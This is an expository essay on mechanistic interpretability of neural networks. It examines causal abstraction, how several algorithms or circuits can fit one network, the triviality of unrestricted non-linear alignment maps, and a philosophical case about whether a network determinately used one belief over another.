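When two algorithms with different intermediate steps fit the same network, switching from one to the other can reverse the conclusion about which belief drove the output. Adding detail to an algorithm can complete or correct that conclusion, and finding a second location in the network for the same variable usually leaves it unchanged.

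### One network, two opposite verdicts

Suppose a network computes three hidden units from H and T, and calls the butler a liar if y is above 0:

a = ReLU(T − H)
b = ReLU(H − T)
c = ReLU(H + T − 1)
y = a + b + c

| H | T | a | b | c | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Unit a always equals K, which is 1 only if the system holds the belief about the train but not the one about the hotel. Whenever H is 1, either b or c is 1, so the verdict follows the rule "H or K" even if someone overwrites a. The program that checks the hotel first is therefore an exact constructive abstraction of this network.

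But b always equals J, the backup in the program that checks the train first, where J = (not T) and H. By the same reasoning, the verdict also follows the rule "T or J" exactly.

In the run where H = T = 1, setting H to 0 while holding a at 0 changes the verdict, which suggests that the hotel belief produced the original verdict and the train belief was an unused backup. Setting T to 0 while holding b at 0 also changes the verdict, which suggests the opposite. A researcher who ran only one of these tests would be confident in a conclusion that the other test contradicts.

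Not every network allows this. If the hidden units were H and K alone, with y = H + K, the inputs (1, 1) and (1, 0) would produce the same hidden activations. J differs between those inputs, so the hidden layer could not encode it, and only the program that checks the hotel first would fit.

### Counting every explanation of a small network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether interpretability researchers' criteria guarantee a single explanation of a network's behaviour. They used networks small enough to search exhaustively. Their main example is a network with two hidden layers of three units each and one output. It computes XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1.

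The researchers searched in two ways. The algorithm-first search, which is the approach of causal abstraction, started with a formula for XOR, such as "at least one input is 1, and not both". They paired each intermediate step with every possible group of units and calculated the IIA of each mapping. They considered a mapping perfect if its IIA was 100%, and counted only minimal mappings, which excludes nested versions of the same mapping. They tested just two formulas and found 159 perfect minimal mappings, including some for each formula.

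The circuit-first search looked for circuits, which are parts of the network that reproduce its behaviour on their own. Removing units and connections in every possible combination yielded 85 circuits that still computed XOR without error. The search then went through each circuit layer by layer, listing the logic gates that each unit's activations could represent. This gave an average of 535.8 interpretations per circuit, or about 45,500 in all.

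The larger number, from the circuit-first search, is weaker evidence than the 159 mappings. Its interpretations only had to be consistent with the circuit's activations on ordinary inputs, whereas the mappings had to predict the results of swaps.

The paper's appendix shows how these interpretations arise, using a circuit from a similar XOR network that had 24 of them. One of the circuit's units was least active when both inputs were 1, more active when only one was, and most active when neither was. The unit represents "not both" if the middle level counts as high activation, and "neither" if it counts as low.

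Other interpretations differ only in the name of a gate. A later unit that receives "not both" and "neither" might copy "not both" or compute the "or" of its two inputs. The two gates would give different results only if "neither" were true and "not both" were false, which is impossible. If we treat gates as the same when they agree on every combination that can occur, the 24 interpretations reduce to six.

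The algorithm-first search of that network tested 56 formulas for XOR, and four had perfect mappings. Two are "at least one, and not both" and "not (both or neither)". Their mappings use the same units and differ only in whether the variables are negated. The other two use the same information and add a redundant step. The four count as different algorithms, but choosing between them would not show that the network relied on one input rather than the other.

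In one set of networks, Méloux and colleagues found an average of 2.7 algorithms and just under ten mappings per network. Much of the variety therefore came from the same algorithm fitting a network in several places. These counts depend on which mappings the search allows, and with no restriction almost any algorithm would fit.

### Wider networks and more tasks

To see whether the problem grows with size, Méloux and colleagues trained networks on simple logic gates and varied the width of the hidden layers:

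| Median number found | 2 units per layer | 5 units per layer |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect minimal mappings | 8 | 3,700 |
| Circuit interpretations | 38 | 910,000 |

These medians exclude networks in which the search found nothing. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one minimal mapping, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation. The circuit figures are lower bounds, because the search covered only circuits that omitted more than 30% of the network.

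Training on several tasks at once had the opposite effect. In networks with three units per layer, both counts fell as the number of logic gates they were trained on rose to four, and did not change significantly after that. A network trained on more tasks presumably has fewer spare parts that could fit an alternative explanation. Language models perform a vast number of tasks, which might limit the number of explanations, but they are also far wider than these networks. The experiments don't show which effect would be stronger.

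Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones. It had two layers of 128 units, followed by three layers of three units and one output. They isolated the narrow final part, gave it the activations that real images produced, and found 3,209 circuits that reproduced its output. Any circuit in the wide part could connect to each of these, so the full network has at least 3,209 circuits if the wide part has one. That is easy to satisfy, because the whole wide part would count as a circuit under their definition.

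The experiment shows that many circuits can exist in a network trained on real images. But it covered only a part of that network as small as the XOR network, and it did not include a search for algorithms or a test of alignments there. It therefore provides no evidence that two different algorithms would both fit a language model.

### Different circuits in language models

Language models contain different circuits for the same task. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) searched GPT-2 for small sets of connections that could complete the sentence about Mary and John with all other connections set to zero. They penalised overlap between searches and found two sets, of 1,158 and 1,289 connections, that shared only 96. Both sets ranked the right name above the wrong one in every test. Across 20 searches, only 11 connections appeared in every set.

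Chen and colleagues conclude that several mechanisms support the task during normal operation. However, setting everything else to zero puts the model in a state it never enters by itself. When they removed either set of connections from the full model, accuracy fell to about 46%, roughly chance, even though most of the other set remained. If the two sets were independent routes, this would be surprising unless the connections they share are essential.

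Different connections may also carry out the same computation. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion weights. The circuits copy a word from earlier in the text, continuing "A B C D … A B C" with "D". Circuits extracted using rare words differed from those extracted using common words, but they generally worked on both kinds of word. In the four larger models, a core that most of the circuits shared recovered at least 99% of their performance, and swaps showed that the internal representations were interchangeable.

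As a control, Makou and colleagues trained small transformers to answer from the prompt after one cue and from memory after another. The same analysis did detect a difference between these two mechanisms. They present their main result as evidence that the non-uniqueness Méloux and colleagues found persists in larger models. It does persist for circuits, but the circuits in this result differed in their location in the network, not in the algorithm they implemented.

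Other results suggest that differences between circuits can affect what they do. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports that a circuit found on one variant of a task often fails on another variant, which suggests that the model uses different mechanisms for different inputs. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) found circuits that were not functionally interchangeable. A researcher therefore has to test whether two circuits do the same thing by running each on the other's inputs or swapping activations between them.

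### Choosing between explanations

Méloux and colleagues found that preferring the simplest explanation did not single one out, and they argue that it would be arbitrary to reject a completely different explanation only because it uses one more unit. The circuit with 24 interpretations was among the 12 sparsest of the 59 circuits in its network, so choosing a sparse circuit does not settle its interpretation either.

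Méloux and colleagues consider two broad responses to the problem that different algorithms can fit the same network. Researchers can accept several explanations, provided that each lets people predict and control the network. Or they can tighten the criteria, for example by requiring a high-level model to account for the network's whole state, except for parts they can show have no causal importance. Méloux and colleagues also acknowledge that a unique explanation may be unattainable, as in physics, where the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of mechanics involve different entities but give the same predictions.

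Someone who only wants to control the network can reasonably accept both explanations. But accepting both doesn't show which belief produced a verdict, since both programs predict the three-unit network's verdicts perfectly. The stricter requirement helps answer that question by ruling out both programs. All three units affect the output, but the program that checks the hotel first omits b and c, and the one that checks the train first omits a and c. A model that includes all three gives neither belief priority.

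Researchers have proposed rival accounts of how networks combine permutations, which are reorderings of a set of objects. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) claimed that these networks represent permutations in terms of matrices and use the matrices to compute the result. *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2023) claimed that they sort permutations into families called cosets. In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) found structure that both accounts had missed and used it to give a fuller account that brings the two closer together.

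They tested the new account by using it to prove a minimum accuracy for each network without trying every input. For reorderings of five objects, the proof ran three times faster than trying every input and guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks. The earlier explanations alone produced no useful guarantee. The test is demanding because anything an explanation gets wrong or leaves out weakens the guarantee. The weaker results for the other 55% suggest the new account is still incomplete for many networks.

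A dispute about modular addition, in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock, has developed similarly. Researchers had proposed two algorithms, "Clock" and "Pizza", for networks with different designs. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, argue that both designs implement the same algorithm. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) fits both to a single, more abstract algorithm, though they differ in detail.

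### When two interpretations are equivalent

Settling such disputes requires a standard for when two interpretations are the same. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) proposes that two interpretations are equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. By this standard, checking the hotel first and checking the train first are different algorithms even though the three-unit network implements both, because the network with y = H + K implements only the hotel-first algorithm. Sun and Toneva equate this kind of overlap with the non-uniqueness that Méloux and colleagues found.

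They also developed a test of whether two networks share an interpretation, which does not require anyone to know what the interpretation is. The test makes variants of each network by altering parts that do not matter for the task. It then asks whether a network's activations are closer to those of its own variant or to those of the other network, where closeness means how well a linear map can turn one set of activations into the other. Each of n rounds makes this comparison once for each network:

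congruity = 1 − |s/n − 1|

Here, s is the number of comparisons in which the network's own variant is at least as close. If the two networks are indistinguishable, this happens about half the time, so s/n is about 1 and congruity is close to 1. If a network's own variant is always closer, s/n is 2 and congruity is 0.

Sun and Toneva tested this on 600 transformers that check whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Each used one of six known procedures, four based on sorting and two on counting. Congruity was high between networks with the same procedure, averaged 0.43 among the four sorting procedures, and was 0.01 between sorting and counting. On the task about Mary and John, congruity averaged 0.13 between GPT-2 and Pythia models, compared with 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families. Earlier studies had found different circuits in the two families.

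The test is useful for deciding whether an explanation of one network is likely to apply to another. It can't show which of two explanations of a single network is right, and it depends on correctly identifying the parts that don't matter.

### Interventions that separate rival models

Rival models of one network are easier to tell apart when they predict different results for some intervention. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues, 2026) starts with a set of candidate models that all fit the observations. Its method finds an intervention for which at least two candidates predict different results, carries it out, and discards every candidate that predicted wrongly. It repeats this until the remaining candidates make the same prediction for every permitted intervention up to a chosen cost. If the original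 set included the true model, those predictions are all correct.

Four rules fit the butler's two inputs. Two interventions are enough to distinguish them, one for each combination of H and T that never occurs.

Khanzadeh and colleagues tested the method on networks that classify whether a selected handwritten digit is at least 5. In the observed images, large digits were nearly red and small ones nearly green, so a network could succeed by using either shape or colour. Ordinary image networks trained on 60,000 such images made no errors on new ones. But when the researchers changed a single digit, the networks' outputs did not match the digits' shapes in 26% of cases.

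In a separate set of networks, built with one unit for perceiving each digit, the method needed an average of 13.6 edits per image to establish how the network would respond to all permitted edits. Its conclusions were correct in all 1,728 runs in which the true model was among the candidates.

The method failed when every candidate shared the same mistake. In some networks, the choice of digit bypassed a unit that all the candidates relied on. The candidates agreed about the effect of changing that unit, so testing it could not distinguish between them. When the researchers allowed interventions on the unit and raised the cost limit, 97% of runs ended with a false guarantee. Twenty random interventions exposed 69% of these errors. A researcher comparing two accounts of belief should therefore try some random swaps in addition to those on which the accounts disagree.

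This method cannot distinguish between the two programs for the three-unit network. They make the same predictions for every intervention on H and T. One also correctly predicts the effect of overwriting a, and the other correctly predicts the effect of overwriting b. No further swap can eliminate either program, so any reason to reject one must come from the rules about which models and mappings to allow.

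## Which mappings between network and algorithm to allow

Two programs can fit the same three-unit network so well that no swap can rule out either one. This happens more often when researchers allow more flexible alignment maps, because a flexible enough map can make almost any algorithm fit. Philosophers faced the same problem decades ago when they asked what makes a physical object a computer.

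### Triviality arguments

In 1988 the philosopher Hilary Putnam argued that, on a naive account of computation, almost every physical system implements every program. John Searle made a similar argument in 1992, using the example of a wall that runs a word processor. Suppose a program passes through the states A, B, A and C, while a pot of cooling water passes through four temperatures. If we label the first and third temperatures A, the second B and the fourth C, the water goes through the program's states in order. With other labels, the same water would implement a different program.

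Chalmers replied that implementation requires more than a matching sequence. We can't learn from the labels what the water would have done if the program had received another input, and no part of the water corresponds to any one of the program's variables. He proposed describing a program as a combinatorial state automaton, whose state is a list of components. A physical system implements the program only if each component corresponds to a separate part of the system and those parts affect one another as the program requires, even in situations that never arise.

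Geiger, Harding and Icard see causal abstraction as a way to make this idea precise. But their definition also lets a researcher re-describe the system with an alignment map before looking for the separate parts, which brings back the triviality problem.

### A theorem about unrestricted maps

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if any invertible map is acceptable, every algorithm for a task fits every network that meets five assumptions:

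1. *One could list the possible inputs.* There may be infinitely many, as with texts of any length, but one could number them 1, 2, 3 and so on.
2. *No layer loses information about the input.* Different inputs always produce different activations.
3. *Every answer stays within reach.* At each layer, some activation vector would make the rest of the network give any answer one chooses.
4. *The algorithm is small enough.* The network has a unit for each of the algorithm's variables, in a suitable order, and at least one unit to spare in every layer.
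5. *The network performs the task correctly.*

To "fit" here means that every swap has the predicted result, provided the inserted values come from real inputs or from other such swaps.

The butler case shows how the proof works. If H and T can vary independently, there are four inputs: both beliefs (1), only the hotel (2), only the train (3) and neither (4). Suppose a network answers all four by the rule "H or T", and a researcher wants to show that it checks the hotel first. That program has the variable K, which is 1 only when the belief about the train has taken over. The researcher can build a map in three steps:

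1. Re-describe the layer so that each coordinate identifies the input by itself. Under input 3, for example, every coordinate has the value 3. This is possible because the four inputs produce four different activation vectors.
2. Assign one coordinate to K and leave another over. Swapping K from input 4 into input 3 then gives the combination (4, 3). There are 12 mixed combinations like this, and none occurs without a swap.
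3. Work out what the program predicts for each mixed combination. When the map runs in reverse, make it turn that combination into an unused activation vector that leads the network to the predicted answer. There are always enough such vectors, because those very close to a suitable one are suitable too.

For (4, 3), the hotel-first program predicts L = 0, because H is 0 in input 3 and K is 0 in input 4. The train-first program predicts L = 1 for the same pair, because T is 1 in input 3. A researcher who favours the train-first program would build another map, with a coordinate for its backup variable, J. The two programs disagree about eight of the 12 mixed combinations, yet each has a map under which every swap succeeds.

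The map itself carries out the algorithm by identifying the two inputs, calculating the answer and inserting a state that produces it. The network only needs to encode its input and be able to give either verdict.

Not every network meets the assumptions. The hand-built network for the pair-matching task violates the second assumption, so no map could make it fit the algorithm that compares x₁ with x₃. But Sutter and colleagues prove that transformers with random weights almost surely meet the second assumption, if one ignores numerical rounding. The third assumption can fail in language models that cannot rank certain words first, although this seems rare in practice.

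### Experiments with non-linear maps

The proof shows that a map exists, but not that anyone could find it. Sutter and colleagues therefore tried to learn such maps from examples, using reversible neural networks, which can compute complicated functions. They tested this approach on the pair-matching task and on completing sentences like the one about Mary and John. The proposed algorithm for the second task has one intermediate variable, which records whether the two names come in the same order both times.

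| Network | Proposed algorithm | IIA with a non-linear map |
|---|---|---|
| small network, trained | compares both pairs | close to 100% in every layer |
| small network, random weights | compares both pairs | over 80% |
| small network, trained | copies the first object | about 50% |
| language models, random weights | tracks the order of the names | 100% |

The networks with random weights had learned neither task, so they did not meet the fifth assumption. But the proof needs that assumption only for states that occur without a swap. After a swap, the map can determine the answer.

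The language models came from the Pythia family and had between 31 million and 410 million weights. Only the two largest learned the task, yet the algorithm could be aligned with all of them. The two smallest aligned less well after training than before.

In the small network, the scores for linear maps fell sharply by the third layer, as in the original DAS experiments. The drop disappeared with non-linear maps, so the earlier conclusion about where the network holds the comparisons depends on allowing only linear maps.

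In the largest language model, an eight-layer non-linear map scored close to 100% throughout training, even though the model didn't begin to learn the task until after about 3,000 steps. A linear map's score roughly followed the model's accuracy and came close to 100% only once training was complete.

### A map that exists may be impossible to learn

For the algorithm that copies the first object, the non-linear maps did no better than guessing. Sutter and colleagues attribute this to reversible networks that were too small, since the hidden activations seemed to encode the first object. This swap is also probably harder to imitate, because the map must compare the new first object with the second object of the base input. A swap of "the left pair matches" only has to transfer a yes or a no.

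Geiger, Harding and Icard say the experiments show that even reversible networks with many layers could not learn the required maps. That is true of the copying algorithm but not of the other cases in the table.

A map that can be learned may still work only on inputs like those it was trained on. The scores in the table come from examples the researchers had not used for training, so the maps had not just memorised particular pairs of inputs. But when the test sentences contained only new names, the IIA was low. A variable for the order of the names should work for any names, so the map had probably learned something about the particular names in its training data.

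### Linear maps

Most researchers avoid the problem by allowing only linear maps, such as the rotations that DAS learns. This is reasonable because units take weighted sums of their inputs, so the next layer can easily use information that lies along a direction. A rotation also has little capacity to compute an answer by itself. Researchers have used linear maps to find variables for arithmetic, sentiment, stored facts and syntax, among other things.

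The disadvantage is that a network may store a variable in another form. Geiger, Harding and Icard describe small recurrent networks that learned to repeat sequences of symbols using what their discoverers called "onion" representations. Each symbol has its own direction, and its position in the sequence determines how far the vector extends along that direction. Suppose the distances for the first three positions are 1, 0.1 and 0.01. The sequence A, B, A then gives 1.01 along A's direction and 0.1 along B's. A linear swap of the coordinate for A therefore cannot replace the third symbol without also changing the first.

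It is less clear how much this matters in large language models. Geiger, Harding and Icard knew of no pretrained large language model in which a causal variable had a truly non-linear representation. Sutter and colleagues cite evidence of non-linear encoding from other researchers, who found that these models arrange the days of the week in a circle and numbers along a helix. However, a circle lies in a plane, so DAS can swap the whole circle by giving the variable two coordinates.

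Even a linear map may have learned part of the task itself in some of the experiments on names, where its IIA was higher than the model's accuracy. Sutter and colleagues are inclined to think that the order of the names is represented linearly, but admit that they cannot justify this formally. Their "dilemma" is that linear maps may miss real variables, but without the restriction to linear maps there is no principled way to decide how complicated a map to allow.

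### Limits on complexity

One could allow non-linear maps but prefer simple ones, which is useful for comparing stages of training. In the largest Pythia model, the eight-layer map worked from the start of training, while maps with one or two layers worked only later. This suggests that the order of the names became easier to read from the model as training went on.

Deciding how much complexity to allow is harder. Researchers who used probes had the same difficulty, because a powerful probe can learn a property itself instead of reading it from the network. They tried measuring how much a probe could memorise and plotting its accuracy against its complexity, but never settled on a standard.

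We also can't use simplicity to choose between two explanations when a symmetry of the model swaps them. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives an example where the two simplest explanations are swapped in this way. The three-unit network that fits both butler programs has the same kind of symmetry. Swapping H and T swaps units a and b, and turns the program that checks the hotel first into the one that checks the train first. Any measure of complexity that treats hotels and trains alike will therefore give both programs the same score.

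### Controls on random networks

In 2009, researchers scanned the brain of a dead salmon while showing it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. The analysis had made many comparisons without correcting for chance.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes a similar check on methods for interpreting neural networks. A researcher applies the same method to several copies of the network with random weights and calculates:

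p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as high) / (1 + number of random networks)

With 20 random networks, the lowest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048. If a non-linear map scores 100% on the trained network and on all 20 random ones, the p-value is 1, and the score is no evidence that the trained network uses the algorithm.

The paper demonstrates the check on probes rather than swaps. Probes on every layer of BERT classified film reviews as positive or negative more accurately than guessing. But none did significantly better than probes on the same layer of 100 random versions of BERT. When the task was identifying parts of speech, only probes on the middle layers significantly outperformed those on the random versions.

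A high p does not show that the trained network lacks the variable, because if the random networks already score 100%, the trained one cannot score higher. A low p shows that the method found something that random weights do not provide, but both programs for the three-unit network could pass the test.

A better control for the butler case would be a network trained to judge butlers by the train alone. If the same search also finds a "hotel" variable that controls the verdict in that network, finding one in the original network is not evidence that the original relied on the hotel. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls random networks a low bar and suggests further controls, such as randomising one block or using a partly trained version of the network.

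### Natural parts

Another option is to require the high-level variables to correspond to natural parts of the system. An example from Geiger, Harding and Icard shows why this is attractive. A circuit for the pair-matching task has two intermediate variables, D₁ and D₂. D₁ records whether the left pair matches, but nothing depends on it. D₂ computes the final answer directly from all four inputs, and the output copies D₂.

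The circuit nevertheless fits the usual algorithm, in which B₁ and B₂ record whether the left and right pairs match, under an invertible map:

B₁ = D₁
B₂ = 1 if D₁ = D₂, and 0 otherwise

If both pairs match, D₁, D₂, B₁ and B₂ are all 1. Under this map, a researcher who wants to set B₁ to 0 and keep B₂ at 1 has to set both D₁ and D₂ to 0. This changes the output to 0, as the algorithm predicts, but overwriting D₁ alone leaves the output at 1.

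The map makes a record that the circuit never uses look like a cause of its answer. To tell whether Clouseau's belief about the hotel was idle, we have to rule out this mistake. We could reject the map because B₂ is just a comparison between an unused record and the answer, rather than a natural part of the circuit.

But we would need a standard for what counts as natural. A standard that allows only individual units also excludes the rotation that revealed the pair-matching algorithm in a trained network. If we allow directions as well, we need a reason to allow nothing beyond them. Intervention results can't provide that reason, because every swap also succeeds under the unnatural map.

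### An independent theory of content

Some philosophers would first settle what each internal state represents, and then accept only mappings consistent with that. For example, a mapping could treat a state as the belief about the hotel only if there were already good reasons to think the state was about the hotel.

This would rule out many artificial maps, but it requires a theory of content that does not depend on the map. On many theories, a state has its content partly because of what produces it and what it affects. The algorithm was supposed to identify those causal relations, so using such a theory to choose the algorithm would be circular.

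Requiring the hotel coordinate to carry information only about the hotel would not be enough. The construction behind the theorem still works if each coordinate assigned to a variable holds only that variable's value, as long as the leftover coordinate holds a full record of the input. The map can combine the assigned coordinates with that record to calculate whatever answer the algorithm predicts.

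### A permissive definition and a demanding explanation

Geiger, Harding and Icard accept the theorem but do not restrict the definition of implementation. If every swap succeeds under a map, anyone who has the map can control the network through the algorithm's variables and change one variable without disturbing the others. An interventionist has no reason to require more than this control. Geiger, Harding and Icard also suggest reading the proof as a method for gaining it, although the method may not be practical.

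They deny that every true claim about implementation is a good explanation. If we wanted to explain only one fixed set of inputs and outputs, in one system at one time, they find it hard to see what we could demand beyond a true claim. But we usually want to know what a system will do in cases we have not observed, or after more training. Tasks are also open-ended, and a list of test questions covers only part of what people mean by "comparing two pairs". They therefore think a good explanation should above all predict new cases.

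They give the example of a child who is shown two shapes and two faces and can tell whether both pairs match or neither does, as opposed to only one matching. If the child does this by comparing the items in each pair and then comparing the results, we should expect the child to succeed when arrows pointing up or down replace the faces, provided that the child can tell the arrows apart. If the child fails, the earlier success came from a narrower method.

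The same test can expose an artificial map. The explanation extends to arrows only if the network itself gives B₂ the right value when given them as input. A map built as a table of known inputs has no entry for arrows. Geiger, Harding and Icard think a map is more likely to extend to new inputs if it uses states native to how the system works. This gives them a practical reason to prefer linear maps in some cases, without requiring every representation to be linear.

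As evidence, they cite a 2025 study by Jing Huang and others, who used only linear maps to locate causal variables in language models. These variables helped predict how the models would behave on altered versions of a task, including versions where other prediction methods could fail. For example, a model that has learned to judge whether a price lies between two limits might receive the price in Canadian dollars or Turkish lira. Roughly, the models succeeded when they matched the new input to an algorithm they already had. The result supports a link between finding such variables and predicting behaviour, but it doesn't show that non-linear maps would have predicted less well.

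The low score on unfamiliar names also supports this criterion, because it revealed a weakness that did not appear in tests with familiar names. Sutter and colleagues also conclude that generalisation should play a crucial part in this kind of analysis.

In the butler case, a researcher could learn a map from stories about one village and test it on stories about a closed café and a cancelled ferry. If the map still worked, that would be good evidence that it had found something the network uses beyond the original examples. Failure would be harder to interpret, because the map might be artificial, a flexible map might need more data, or the network might have a real variable that it uses only for hotels.

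Predicting new cases does not always single out one algorithm. If the three-unit network processed every new story through the same units, both of its programs would still predict its verdicts and the results of swaps on their own variables. The question about Clouseau concerns a single verdict, which is close to the case where Geiger, Harding and Icard see no further requirement to impose. New cases can show which variables a system generally uses, but they are only indirect evidence of which belief it used for that verdict.

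## Whether there is a fact about which belief was used

According to Ramsey and colleagues, common sense treats the question of what Clouseau based his conclusion on as an empirical one that "typically has a determinate answer". Causal abstraction suggests an argument that the same is true of a network:

1. "The network used its belief about the hotel and not its belief about the train" says what would happen under interventions on those beliefs.
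2. A successful alignment establishes what would happen.
3. No equally good alignment reverses the answer.
4. There is therefore a determinate fact about which belief the network used.

The conclusion follows from the premises, but the first two need qualifying and the third is false of some networks.

### Testing for an idle belief

The philosopher Andy Clark defended a simple version of the first premise, as Stich explains in *Do True Believers Exist?*. Clark agreed that it must make sense to say that one particular belief caused an action, but he thought this did not require a separate part of the network for each belief. On his test, a belief caused an action if the person would not have acted without it. Suppose someone sees a car crash and dials 999, the British emergency number. They would not have called without the belief that there had been a crash, but they still would have called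 without their belief that cats have fur. The test picks out the right belief here, even if the two beliefs share every weight in the system.

Stich replied with the Clouseau case. Suppose the belief about the train led Clouseau to his conclusion. Without that belief, he might still have reached the same conclusion by remembering that the hotel was closed. Clark's test would then imply that the belief about the train was not a cause, although it was.

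A researcher can avoid this mistake by removing one belief while holding the backup at its actual value, as in the program with the variable K. So the first premise is acceptable only if the interventions include holding other variables fixed. This is awkward for Clark, who wanted a test that did not depend on finding separate parts, because a researcher has to find the backup before holding it fixed. A successful alignment would still support his claim that individual beliefs have effects. It would not show that the system grasps the relevant concepts or has a conscious mental life, both of which Clark required of a true believer.

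### Two circuits with the same judgement

The second premise assumes that intervening through an alignment is a way of intervening on the belief itself. The circuit with the unused record D₁, which Geiger and colleagues call M\*, casts doubt on this. The table compares it with M, the usual circuit for the pair-matching task:

| | Circuit M | Circuit M\* |
|---|---|---|
| First intermediate variable | B₁ = 1 if x₁ = x₂ | D₁ = 1 if x₁ = x₂ |
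| Second intermediate variable | B₂ = 1 if x₃ = x₄ | D₂ = 1 if both pairs match or neither does |
| Output | C = 1 if B₁ = B₂ | C = D₂ |

Both circuits contain a correct judgement about whether the left pair matches, but only M uses it. When all four inputs are 1, setting B₁ to 0 in M changes the output to 0, while setting D₁ to 0 in M\* leaves the output at 1. The objects in the left pair still matter in M\*, because changing x₁ changes D₂. Similarly, Clouseau might react to the news that the hotel has closed without using the belief he formed from it.

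The invertible map that turns M\* into M sets B₁ equal to D₁ and makes B₂ record whether D₁ = D₂. The next table applies it to four versions of the run in which all inputs are 1:

| Change to M\* | D₁ | D₂ | B₁ under the map | B₂ under the map | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| set D₁ to 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| set D₂ to 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| set both to 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

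In every row, the output is 1 exactly when B₁ = B₂, which is the rule of circuit M. A researcher who uses this map will therefore find that changing B₁ alone changes the output, and will report that the circuit used its judgement about the left pair.

The last two rows show what is wrong with that report. In both, the output changes because D₂ changes. The value of D₁ has no effect on the output, yet it determines whether the map describes the change as a change in B₁ or in B₂, and so which judgement is credited with the output.

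To set B₁ to 0 on any input, a researcher has to fix D₁ at 0 and also give D₂ a new rule, under which it is 1 only if x₃ and x₄ differ. (Geiger and colleagues print 1 as the value for D₁ in this step, but under their own map that would set B₁ to 1.)

Geiger and colleagues argue that whatever in M\* carries the content "the two shapes are the same" has to be understood in terms of the operation that puts the circuit into the relevant state, not simply as a set of points in the circuit's state space. When x₁ and x₂ are both 1, setting B₁ to 1 does not change the circuit's behavior. In that sense, they say, the circuit already represents the pair as matching.

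This is a consistent account of representation, but it makes the judgement depend on what someone could do to the circuit. The question about Clouseau is what happened in him when nobody intervened. For that question, the second premise holds only if the alignment picks out something the system itself uses.

### When alignments disagree

M\* is also a counterexample to the third premise if every invertible map is acceptable. The description of the circuit as it stands and the description through the map are both exact, but the circuit used its judgement about the left pair only according to the second.

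Allowing only linear maps prevents M\* from turning into M. Suppose D₁ and D₂ are units in a network and the output is "yes" when D₂ is above one half. After any linear re-description, D₂ is a weighted sum of the new coordinates. No weighted sum of two variables is above a threshold exactly when the variables agree, so circuit M's rule cannot fit.

The restriction does not help with the three-unit network that fits both butler programs, because each program reads its backup directly from a single unit and needs no map.

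In other networks, the third premise is true no matter how permissive we are about maps. In the network whose two hidden units carry H and K, only the program that checks the hotel first can fit the network, because no invertible map can recover information that the layer has lost. In the run where H = T = 1, the hidden layer kept no information about the train belief, and the network used the belief about the hotel.

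These cases suggest a rule for deciding when there is a fact of the matter. It is a proposal, not an established definition:

*Given a list of rival algorithms and a class of allowed maps, the claim that a network used one belief and not another is determinate if every algorithm that fits gives the same answer.*

The rule resembles supervaluationism, a theory of vague words on which a man is definitely bald if he counts as bald on every acceptable way of drawing the line. It gives these results:

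| Network and question | Rival algorithms | Linear maps only | Any invertible map |
|---|---|---|---|
| units H and K: hotel or train? | hotel first, train first | hotel | hotel |
| units a, b and c: hotel or train? | hotel first, train first | no determinate answer | no determinate answer |
| M\*: did it use its judgement about the left pair? | M, M\* | no | no determinate answer |

At least one algorithm on the list has to fit the network. Otherwise the rule would count a claim as determinate whenever nobody could find any beliefs in the network, because there would be no fitting algorithms with conflicting answers. The list should also leave out algorithms that can't answer the question. For example, the bare rule "H or T" fits both butler networks in the table, but it contains no backup, so it cannot show whether one belief pre-empted the other.

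The choice of rivals matters as much as the choice of maps. We can rewrite the output of M\* as C = D₁ + (D₂ − D₁), which describes the circuit with two new variables, D₁ and the difference D₂ − D₁. The map is linear and invertible. If we hold the difference fixed and set D₁ to 0, the output changes, so D₁ now looks like a cause. If we added this description to the list, the last row would no longer have a determinate answer. The obvious reason to leave it out is that the difference only cancels a contribution that D₁ never made, but that is a judgement about what makes a good algorithm, not an experimental result.

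A claim can also fail this rule more easily than it can pass. One good alignment with the opposite answer shows that the claim is not determinate, but to pass, the claim must hold under every good alignment, including any that nobody has tried. Researchers can search exhaustively only in very small networks. For a language model, someone who thinks it checks the hotel first could rerun distributed alignment search with the predictions of the program that checks the train first. If this second search also succeeded on new inputs, they would have to withdraw the claim. If it failed, the claim would be better supported, though the search might have missed an alignment that exists.

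### Four views about the facts

Many researchers write as if each network had one correct description. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, cite reviews that refer to a network's "true" features or to carving it at its joints. The best argument for this view is a case like M\*, where it is hard to believe that D₁ helped produce the output, even though a map exists under which it seems to.

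The difficulty is to find a standard that picks out the correct description. One candidate is completeness, the requirement to account for every unit that affects the output, which gives neither belief priority in the three-unit network as it stands. But suppose we rotate the activations of b and c to get two coordinates proportional to b + c and b − c. On every input, b + c equals H, while a equals K. The output is therefore:

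y = a + (b + c) = K + H

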